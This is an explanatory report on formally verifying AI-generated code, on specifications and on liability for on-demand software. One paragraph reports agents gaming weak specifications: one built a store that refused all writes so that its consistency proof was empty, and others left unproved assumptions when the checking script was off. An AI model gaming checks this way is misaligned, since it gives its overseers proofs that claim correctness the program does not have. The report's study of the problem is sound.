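The main languages for verifying code differ in how much of the proof they automate. Dafny, and Verus for Rust programs, pass most of the small logical steps to an automatic solver. In Lean and Rocq, the writer normally supplies the steps, often with the help of automated tactics, and a small trusted program checks them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary models thousands of formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof. The table compares their results with those of Agarwal and colleagues (2026).

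| Language | Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Agarwal and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% (code and proof) | 62 of 62 (code and proof) |
| Rust with Verus | 44% (code and proof) | 838 of 849 (proof only) |
| Lean | 27% (code and proof) | 176 of 189 (code and proof) |

The table's two columns cover different tasks, so it overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount. The best earlier system had solved 38 of the same 189 Lean tasks, which is a fairer baseline.

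Agarwal and colleagues' method, Inductive Deductive Synthesis, has agents write the program and its proof together. An agent that finishes the program first may find hours later that its design makes the proof unmanageable. Instead, the agent writes part of each and marks the gaps, and the proof assistant Rocq checks whether the pieces fit so far. If the agent gets stuck, another agent suggests an intermediate result to prove, or starts again with a new design based on a record of what failed.

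The method was tested on seven specifications for key-value stores that keep copies of the data on several machines. One required that a user who saves a value can always see it on the next read, whichever machine replies. The method produced a program and proof for all seven, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. Codex and Claude Code, given the same prompt, proof checker and budget, each succeeded on two. On one of the hardest specifications, the first design treated each machine's data as a single object, and the proof stalled. The second design gave every key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key.

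Ordinary generation did badly on this kind of program. Agarwal and colleagues described four of the properties to Codex in plain English and took the best of 100 attempts at each. None of the four selected programs met its specification.

Simpler programs are now very cheap to prove correct. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. When it was published in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable Verus proof on the first attempt for 14% of the problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the problems into Lean and used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove them. By October the model had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. Some of the gain came from changing the language and allowing repeated attempts. But the much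 smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also proved all ten theorems in a sample at every effort setting except the lowest.

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, so writing the proof is a shrinking obstacle to verifying code.

### When the specification is too weak

In all these experiments, the model started with a specification. If the specification is too weak, the proof may be easy to write and worth nothing. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output is in order:

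for all positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. One could try to repair the specification as follows, using the input [3, 1, 3]:

- Require the output to be as long as the input. The program can now return [0, 0, 0].
- Require it to contain the same values as well. The program can return [1, 1, 3], which has the right length and the right values but the wrong number of each.
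- Require it to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every value appears exactly as often in both lists. Together with the rule about order, this leaves only [1, 3, 3].

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the permutation rule in its specification for the similar task of sorting only every third number.

The repaired specification still sets no limit on how long the program may take. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced proved programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated the programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests, only six passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory, and none failed for giving a wrong answer.

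Models sometimes exploit weak specifications unprompted. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, an agent built a store that refused every request to save data. The proof that the store's data stayed consistent was valid because the store never held any data. A fixed script normally checks for such tricks. When the researchers switched it off, only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Five produced an empty proof like this one, and nine left unproved assumptions in place. With the script on, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof and the other ran out of budget.

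A program can be "verified" without any proof that its answers are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier method of generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of small tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether they would eventually stop and had proved nothing general about their answers. The method did not instruct the model to write postconditions, so the main fault lies in reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

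Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 15% failed on another. Specifications that missed part of the task could explain these failures, although errors in the tests or in translating the programs could also have contributed.

### Who writes the specification?

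Someone who asks for an expense tool in one sentence can't write a postcondition in Dafny, or tell whether one is right. A model would have to derive the specification from the request, which seems harder than writing the program. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote working code from the plain description for 92% of the problems but an acceptable specification for only 48%.

Yang and colleagues report a much lower figure. They asked six models, the newest from late 2025, for specifications of 164 small programming tasks. To succeed, a specification had to accept every correct result in a set of tests and reject results that the researchers had altered. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the tasks.

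That score understates how well the models write specifications. In this framework, a specification counts as accepting a result only if a model can prove that it does. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164 tasks. Gemini's own specifications succeeded on 46, so much of the difficulty was probably in the proofs.

With on-demand software, the same model may write both the code and the specification. The specification could then repeat a mistake in the code, and the proof would still succeed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this risk. They gave models a contest problem and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against. For the 903 incorrect programs, each of three models wrote a specification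 that matched the problem only about a quarter of the time.

Most of the bad specifications didn't let a faulty program through. GPT-5.5's specifications passed 33 of the 903 faulty programs, and in 27 of those cases the specification reproduced the program's mistake. But they also passed only 126 of the 500 correct programs. A correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so passing was real evidence of correctness. Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning mode, so current assistants would probably do better.

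Wang and colleagues had the model work out what the program should do before it looked at the code, but this barely changed the number of wrong programs with a faithful specification. Adding rounds of correction raised the share of wrong programs that had one from 25% to 29%. Correction sometimes made the result worse, because a model that sees a failed proof can't always tell whether the specification or the program is wrong.

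The person still has to confirm that the specification describes what they want. Only they or their employer can decide whether a December purchase with a January receipt belongs in this year's claim. Examples are easier to judge than formulas. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checked generated Dafny specifications against test cases, including some that were supposed to fail. In several programs, the test cases revealed that the postcondition was missing or too weak, even though the verifier had accepted the code.

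For the expense tool, the person could give an example in which a hotel stay has two receipts and the claim must include the stay once. This works only if somebody thinks of the example. Agarwal and colleagues suggest an agent that questions the person until it has found the ambiguities in the request, but they haven't built one.

An incomplete specification can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which models derived postconditions from plain descriptions of functions in large Java projects. The postconditions caught one in eight of a set of real bugs. A rule that no invoice number may appear twice in a claim would catch many duplicate claims, though it wouldn't prove the whole expense tool correct.

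Some parts of the request may never have a precise specification. A work receipt has no mathematical definition, and hotels can word their emails however they like. One could prove that the tool adds up every amount it extracts and counts each invoice number once, but would still have to test whether it finds the right emails and the right amount in each.

### From the proof to the running program

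A proof also depends on assumptions about everything the program interacts with. Suppose the proof for the expense tool assumes that a search returns every matching email, but the mail service returns only the first hundred. The tool will then leave out receipts, although the proof contains no error. Hu and colleagues point out that such a proof fails silently, because nothing in it shows that an assumption is false. They doubt that anyone can describe real hardware completely enough to rule this out. A mail service that its owner updates every week is probably also too hard to describe that completely.

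The program proved correct may also differ from the one that runs. Agarwal and colleagues prove their stores correct in Rocq and then translate them automatically into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Their guarantee depends on the translator, the OCaml compiler and the software that runs the stores all working correctly.

Serbanuta and colleagues translate in the other direction, from finished Rust code into Lean. If their translator changed what a program did, the Lean proof would be about the wrong program. To look for such errors, they ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust original. These results are reassuring, but they cover only about a tenth of the programs, and confidence that the proofs apply to the Rust code still depends partly on testing. They also had to rewrite the specifications for their system. The benchmark's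 tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 rewritten specifications, and the others depended on review, mostly by an AI agent.

Necula and Lee proved facts about the machine code itself, so their proofs did not depend on a correct translation from source code. In other systems, an attestation can tie the proof to the compiled file, but it can't correct errors introduced in translation.

A proof also no longer applies once a model rewrites the program. Hu and colleagues prefer a mediator that checks the program's actions, partly because the mediator's rules stay the same when the code changes. At Serbanuta and colleagues' prices, proving a short function again would cost about a dollar and take a few minutes, which is acceptable for a yearly expense claim, but few people would wait seven hours and pay $106 for a proof.

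Experience with one proof can make the next faster and cheaper. When Agarwal and colleagues gave an agent notes from a simpler store, a related one took three hours instead of five and cost $62 instead of $93. But for a tool that already works, it is cheapest to keep the proved version and run it again next year, after checking that the mail service and the claim form haven't changed.

### Protocol-Driven Development

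*Protocol-Driven Development*, by He and Yu, combines these methods. It proposes keeping a precise set of rules, called a protocol, and treating the code as replaceable. A protocol has three parts, written 𝒫 = (𝒮, ℬ, 𝒪).

| Part | What it controls | A possible rule for the expense tool |
|---|---|---|
| Structural rules (𝒮) | The form of inputs and outputs | A claim has one payee, one total and a list of attachments |
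| Behavioural rules (ℬ) | How results must relate to inputs | Adding a second copy of an invoice leaves the total unchanged |
| Operational rules (𝒪) | What the program may reach and use | It may read mail and file one claim, and must finish within five minutes |

People agree on the protocol and seal it before the model writes any code, so the model can't weaken the rules. The model then proposes a program, and a trusted validator checks all three parts. If the program fails, the model tries again. If it passes, the validator adds the signed result to the program's evidence chain. Monitors keep checking the program while it is in use and report any violations to the model to guide the next version.

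A validator can check the behavioural rule in the table without knowing the right total, which an ordinary test requires. The validator can run the tool on a sample mailbox, add a copy of one invoice, run the tool again and compare the two totals. It could repeat this on hundreds of invented mailboxes.

He and Yu prove that every program the validator accepts will obey the protocol if the validator is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a program that breaks a rule. They also prove that a newly generated program can replace an old one without disrupting anything that relies only on what the protocol guarantees.

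These conditions are hard to meet. He and Yu allow the validator to check behavioural rules with random tests, but no finite number of random tests makes a validator sound. Compliance with the operational rules is more certain if a sandbox enforces them every time the program runs. Watching for violations only during a trial run could, like random testing, miss violations that other inputs trigger.

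The condition on replacement is also hard to meet. Suppose the employer's finance office is used to seeing attachments in date order, although no rule requires it. A new version of the tool that lists them by amount could follow the whole protocol and still cause trouble. Kirsch's warning about regenerated code concerns this kind of undocumented behaviour.

He and Yu acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the validator is unsound or the protocol omits something important. Their paper contributes definitions, a design and conditional proofs, but it doesn't establish how long a good protocol takes to write or how many faulty programs would get past one.

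The approach looks most promising where many people need similar tools. An employer could write one protocol for expense claims and apply it to every tool that its employees' assistants generate. After a complaint about hotels that send two receipts, the employer could add a rule against duplicates, which every later tool would have to satisfy. An unusual request would have no protocol to reuse, so the model that wrote the code would probably have to draft the rules as well.

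## Who repairs the code, and who answers for harm?

An employer can apply its protocol for expense claims only to tools it knows about. Companies usually learn of new code when a programmer commits it to the shared repository that holds the team's software. The commit sets off a colleague's review, a security scan and a check of the packages the code uses. A script that somebody generates, runs and deletes never reaches the repository, so it gets none of these checks. tianpan.co's *Single-Use Software*, an opinion post, describes a fifty-line script that an AI agent wrote to reconcile two data exports with different column names. The post's author deleted the script ninety seconds after asking for it.

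Deleting a script doesn't undo what it did. Its emails have already gone out, and the rows it wrote stay in the database, where other systems may treat them as correct. If the expense tool claims the same hotel stay twice and is then deleted, the finance office has a wrong claim and can't examine the program that made it.

It is also unclear who should maintain such code while it exists. Acharya observes that programmers who adapt code from a known source come to understand it as they work, and so feel it is theirs. Someone who accepts a model's code almost unchanged may not. Acharya quotes Simon Willison's rule for production software: "I won't commit any code I couldn't explain". This is a good rule for programmers, but it doesn't help an accountant who asks for an expense tool, since the accountant can't explain code and never commits any.

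### Temporary scripts that stay

Some throwaway scripts prove useful. Somebody runs one again, then puts it on a schedule, and a year and a half later a department depends on a program with no tests and no owner. This happened long before AI, but there are now far more scripts to start with. tianpan.co proposes four rules for deciding when a script has stopped being temporary:

- If someone reaches for the same script a third time, it needs a name, an owner and a place in the repository.
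- If a second person uses it, it needs written instructions and fixed versions of its packages.
- If it writes data that anything else reads, it is no longer disposable, however rarely it runs.
- If it runs unattended, it needs monitoring and a person who gets the alert when it fails.

Under the third rule, the expense tool stops being disposable the first time it runs, because the finance office reads the claim. That seems right for a tool that moves money. But applied literally, the rule would also cover any script that updates a shared spreadsheet, and most employees would ignore it. Under the first rule, a tool that the assistant writes anew each year would always count as disposable, because no single script runs a third time, although the company depends on the tool just as much.

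These are one practitioner's rules, and the post offers no evidence that they work. They also rely on the person who made the script to notice that its status has changed. An employer could detect some of these changes itself, for example by having the expense system flag claims submitted by a program instead of through the usual form.

### Repair without a common version

When a researcher finds a security flaw in a commercial app, the developer normally works out which versions have it, fixes the code once, gives the fixed version a number and sends it to everyone who has the app. Users and IT departments can then check which version they are running.

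Suppose ten thousand people have expense tools written by a model that often includes the file-name flaw, which lets a stranger's attachment overwrite other files. Some tools are in Python and some in JavaScript, and the flaw is in a different place in each, so a patch for one would not work on another. Perhaps a third of the tools don't have the flaw at all. Nobody has a list of the tools or their owners.

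Professional software could develop the same problem. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) reports that users can install OpenAI's Symphony, a tool for coordinating coding agents, by giving its specification to their own coding agent, which writes a version in whatever language they like. Lukaas Kruger, founder of the consultancy Klarus, told LeadDev that if every installation differs slightly, "incident response becomes an archaeology problem". Regulated companies have to show exactly which code was running at the time of an incident, and that somebody had tested and authorised it.

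The provider could fix the model or add a line to its standing instructions, but either change would protect only tools written afterwards. Existing tools could instead be regenerated, which is how Liu and colleagues maintain their key-value stores. An auditing agent inspects the code at intervals, and when it finds a shortcut that breaks an unstated rule, it writes a test that later versions must pass. In one run, which cost $79 and took just under twelve hours, a version of the store could return a half-overwritten value about once in 225 million reads. Ordinary tests and code review would almost certainly have missed a fault that rare.

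A test like this can help repair the same flaw in programs that share no code. For the expense tools, it might send an attachment with a dangerous name and check that nothing outside the receipts folder changes. Willison told LeadDev that a future open-source project might consist of just a specification and a detailed set of tests that work in any programming language. Someone would still have to run each new test on all ten thousand laptops.

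Regeneration can also replace a known flaw with an unknown one. Liu and colleagues checked their finished stores against the demands of real use and found that none reclaimed storage space, because the performance tests lasted thirty seconds and space never ran out. Several stores would eventually reach a fixed limit and shut down. Another discarded new data in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare".

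The alternative is to repair each program where it is. Software companies have some experience of this with *forks*, modified copies of a project that are maintained separately. In *Automating fork maintenance with AI agents* (2026), the AI company Cohere describes using agents to keep its fork of vLLM, a program for running language models, up to date with the official version. Cohere says this cut the work for each new release from weeks to days, with people reviewing only the outcome. *MOVis* (2026) describes a tool that helps developers find fixes that one variant of a program has and another lacks. In both cases the variants descend from the same code, so a fix in one has a recognisable place in the others. Two generated expense tools may have only the request in common. An agent could still read a description of the flaw and look for it in each tool, but Cohere's account of one fork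 maintained by its own engineers doesn't show how well that would work.

Willison prefers to keep most of the software standard. Vendors would supply a well-tested core with backups and security audits, and people would generate only the interface or add-ons they want. In the expense example, the employer could set its own system to reject any claim with an invoice number it has already paid. That would stop duplicate claims from every tool, provided the two receipts for a stay carry the same number. It would not protect files from being overwritten, because those are on the employees' laptops.

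Willison's arrangement would also keep someone responsible for the core. LeadDev reports that some online commentators think companies may like distributing specifications because users would then have to deal with bugs in the finished software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of ordinary software to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Under the Act's original timetable, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. These rules suit an assistant's desktop app, which has a maker, a version number and a way to receive updates, but they are a poor fit for the expense tool. If the assistant's provider counts as the tool's manufacturer, it may have to spend years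 repairing millions of scripts that it can't find. If the user counts as the manufacturer, the Act probably imposes no duty at all, because it applies to products supplied commercially.

### Four parties to one bad claim

Suppose the expense tool submits a claim for $1,420 when the right total is $1,240, and the employer pays it. Suppose a planted instruction also makes the tool forward the person's mail to a stranger. The person, the assistant's provider, the platform that ran the code and the employer could each bear some responsibility.

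The person asked for the tool, connected the mailbox and submitted the claim under their own name, so the employer can reasonably expect the extra $180 back. The person is harder to blame for the leak, since they couldn't have found the forwarding line by reading the code. An honest mistake is not usually fraud, but filing the claim after noticing that the total was too high could be.

The provider chose the model, trained it or bought access to it, and wrote its standing instructions. Of the four, only the provider could have made the model less likely to follow planted text. In its defence, it never saw the employer's expense rules, and it may have warned the person to check the result.

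The platform is often the same company as the provider. When it is separate, its responsibility for harm depends on what it controlled. A hosting service that publishes apps to the whole internet by default has made a choice that affects every customer. A service that ran the expense tool in a sound sandbox, with exactly the connections the user requested, is much less responsible.

The employer may have approved the assistant and encouraged staff to use it, and could have checked claims for repeated invoices. If the mailbox held customers' letters, the customers would probably complain to the employer, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work.

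Providers' contracts shift risk towards the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for US users required them to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. The terms also capped OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that would be $240, enough to cover the overpaid hotel bill but not much of the harm from a stolen mailbox. Courts don't enforce every such term, and consumer law in many countries limits them.

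Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law applies to developers and users alike, so it doesn't settle which of them should pay.

### What the EU's new product law covers

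The EU's Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve countries had drafts and five had made no known public progress. People in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national rules for a time.

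The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Neither of the expense tool's two harms is on the list.

| What the tool does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Claims $180 too much from the employer | No. The employer is a company, and a purely financial loss doesn't count |
| Forwards private letters to a stranger | No, though data protection law may allow a separate claim |
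| Deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes, if a defective product caused the deletion |
| Deletes photos that the person can restore free of charge from a backup | Probably not, because there may be no financial loss |
| Deletes a mailbox used for both work and private letters | No. The directive excludes data used even partly for work |

So the directive would help some victims of on-demand software, but not those harmed by the failures that seem most likely in office work. Contracts, data protection law and national negligence rules still govern those failures.

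### Is a program for one person a product?

Liability for the deleted photos still requires that somebody placed a defective product on the market. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition does not require more than one customer, so a company that writes and supplies a single expense tool could meet it.

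The provider could reply that it supplied a service, which the directive doesn't cover as such, or only information. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. That distinction is hard to apply to a Python script, because its source code is also the file that runs. An assistant might be supplying information if it prints the script for the person to copy, but software if it runs the script itself.

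The provider could also argue that the user is the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who "has a product designed" and anyone who makes a product for their own use. But a private person who makes a tool for themselves isn't supplying it commercially, so accepting this argument would leave nobody liable. The result could be different at work, where using a product for the first time in the course of business can count as putting it into service. That arguably makes the employer liable if the tool injures someone or destroys their private data.

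A claimant could more simply treat the assistant itself as the product. The provider certainly supplies the assistant commercially, and the preamble states that AI providers count as manufacturers. It adds that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Writing a script that deletes photos would then be a defect in the assistant, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether the script is also a product. This argument seems stronger, but the law is only now taking effect and no court has tested the argument under it.

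Several other provisions would help the claimant:

- Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that the AI makes mistakes is not a complete defence.
- Foreseeable use includes mistakes that people make through lack of concentration. A provider that knows users click through permission prompts may find it hard to rely on the user's click.
- If an outsider exploits a weakness in the product, the manufacturer's liability stays the same. This would matter in a case of prompt injection.
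- Contracts can't limit or exclude the liability, so a cap like OpenAI's would have no effect on harm that the directive covers.

Claimants normally have to prove that a defect existed and that it caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. A good provenance record could therefore determine the outcome of a case when the script itself no longer exists.

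The directive also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule suits identical products, such as a batch of kettles. It would hardly cover thousands of different expense tools, but it might cover copies of one version of the assistant that wrote them, which gives claimants another reason to focus on the assistant.

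A court can reduce what the provider pays if the person harmed was careless, and in most countries a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks unpromising for prompt injection, which is already well known. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so someone who generates a tool at home with a model from a volunteer project may have nobody to claim against.

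### What app stores allow

App stores have already had to deal with on-demand software, because their safety checks assume that an app changes little after review. As of April 2026, rule 2.5.2 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* required apps to be self-contained and did not allow them to "download, install, or execute code" that introduces or changes features. Educational apps that teach programming had a limited exception, provided the user could see and edit all the code.

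An app that writes other apps and runs them on the phone seems to break this rule by design. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* reported that Apple was holding back updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode. An Apple spokesperson said the policy was not aimed at vibe coding. People familiar with the matter said Apple would probably approve Replit's update if generated apps opened in an external browser instead of inside Replit, and that Vibecode would have to drop some of its ability to generate software.

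The dispute over another app builder, Anything, suggests the boundary was less clear than that. Its makers submitted an update that moved previews to a web browser. Apple rejected it and removed the whole app on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Anything was back by 3 April, but index.vn's *Apple blocks AI programming apps*, which retells a TechCrunch report, says Apple removed it twice.

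Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the app downloads new code after approval. iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026) reports that Masad was prepared to go to court over the dispute. Two weeks later, Apple approved Replit's first update in four months. Masad said the companies had "worked things out", but AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained whether the previews had changed. Other developers therefore can't tell from this case what Apple will accept.

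They would also struggle to challenge a removal in court. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled against Musi, a music app, holding that Apple's developer agreement lets the company remove apps "with or without cause", according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Takedown Lawsuit Explained*. The article adds that Apple was building AI coding features into Xcode, its developer tool, at about the time it blocked the others. The two cases differ because apps made with Xcode still go through review before they reach the store, but Apple has a commercial interest in where the boundary lies.

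Apple continues to tighten its rules on apps that turn out not to be what they seemed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that an October revision added rule 2.5.19, which targets "bait-and-switch" apps.

Rule 2.5.2 addresses a real security concern, because a reviewer can examine an app builder but not the programs that people will later make with it. Those programs would still be unreviewed if they opened in a browser, but the browser's sandbox would keep them from using the approved app's permissions. The store's rules cover only some on-demand software. If an assistant runs the expense tool on its provider's servers, the phone may not execute any new code, but the tool can still send mail and file claims.

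### Should the duty fall on providers?

The best argument for making providers responsible is that they can prevent many failures with little effort. In Deng and colleagues' tests, adding a few words about production more than halved how often old flaws returned. A provider could put similar words in its standing instructions and improve the code for every user, including those who would never think to ask. It also receives complaints from all its users, so it might spot a fault that each of them would see as bad luck. If providers had no such responsibility, a company could avoid responsibility for its software by having each customer's assistant write it.

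But the provider often doesn't know what the right program would be. It can't see the employer's rules, and the user can make a harmless script dangerous by running it with access to a bank account. A provider facing claims for every wrong total might refuse to write anything that handles money. It might also keep detailed logs of its users' mail to defend itself. Large companies could absorb these costs more easily than small ones, and people who wanted fewer restrictions could switch to free models with no provider to sue.

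These objections count against making providers guarantee every result, but much less against requiring them to avoid known security mistakes, resist planted instructions as well as current methods allow, and give each tool little access at first. Providers control all of those things. The person would still answer for facts that only they knew, and the employer for checks that only its own system could make.

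The duplicated hotel receipt would remain a hard case under this division. The person may not know that the hotel sends two copies, the provider has never seen the mailbox, and the employer sees only a plausible total. If the claim lists each invoice number, the employer can most easily catch the mistake. If the claim contains only a total, which is better for the person's privacy, the provider might be expected to make the tool check for duplicates, at least once other users have reported the problem.
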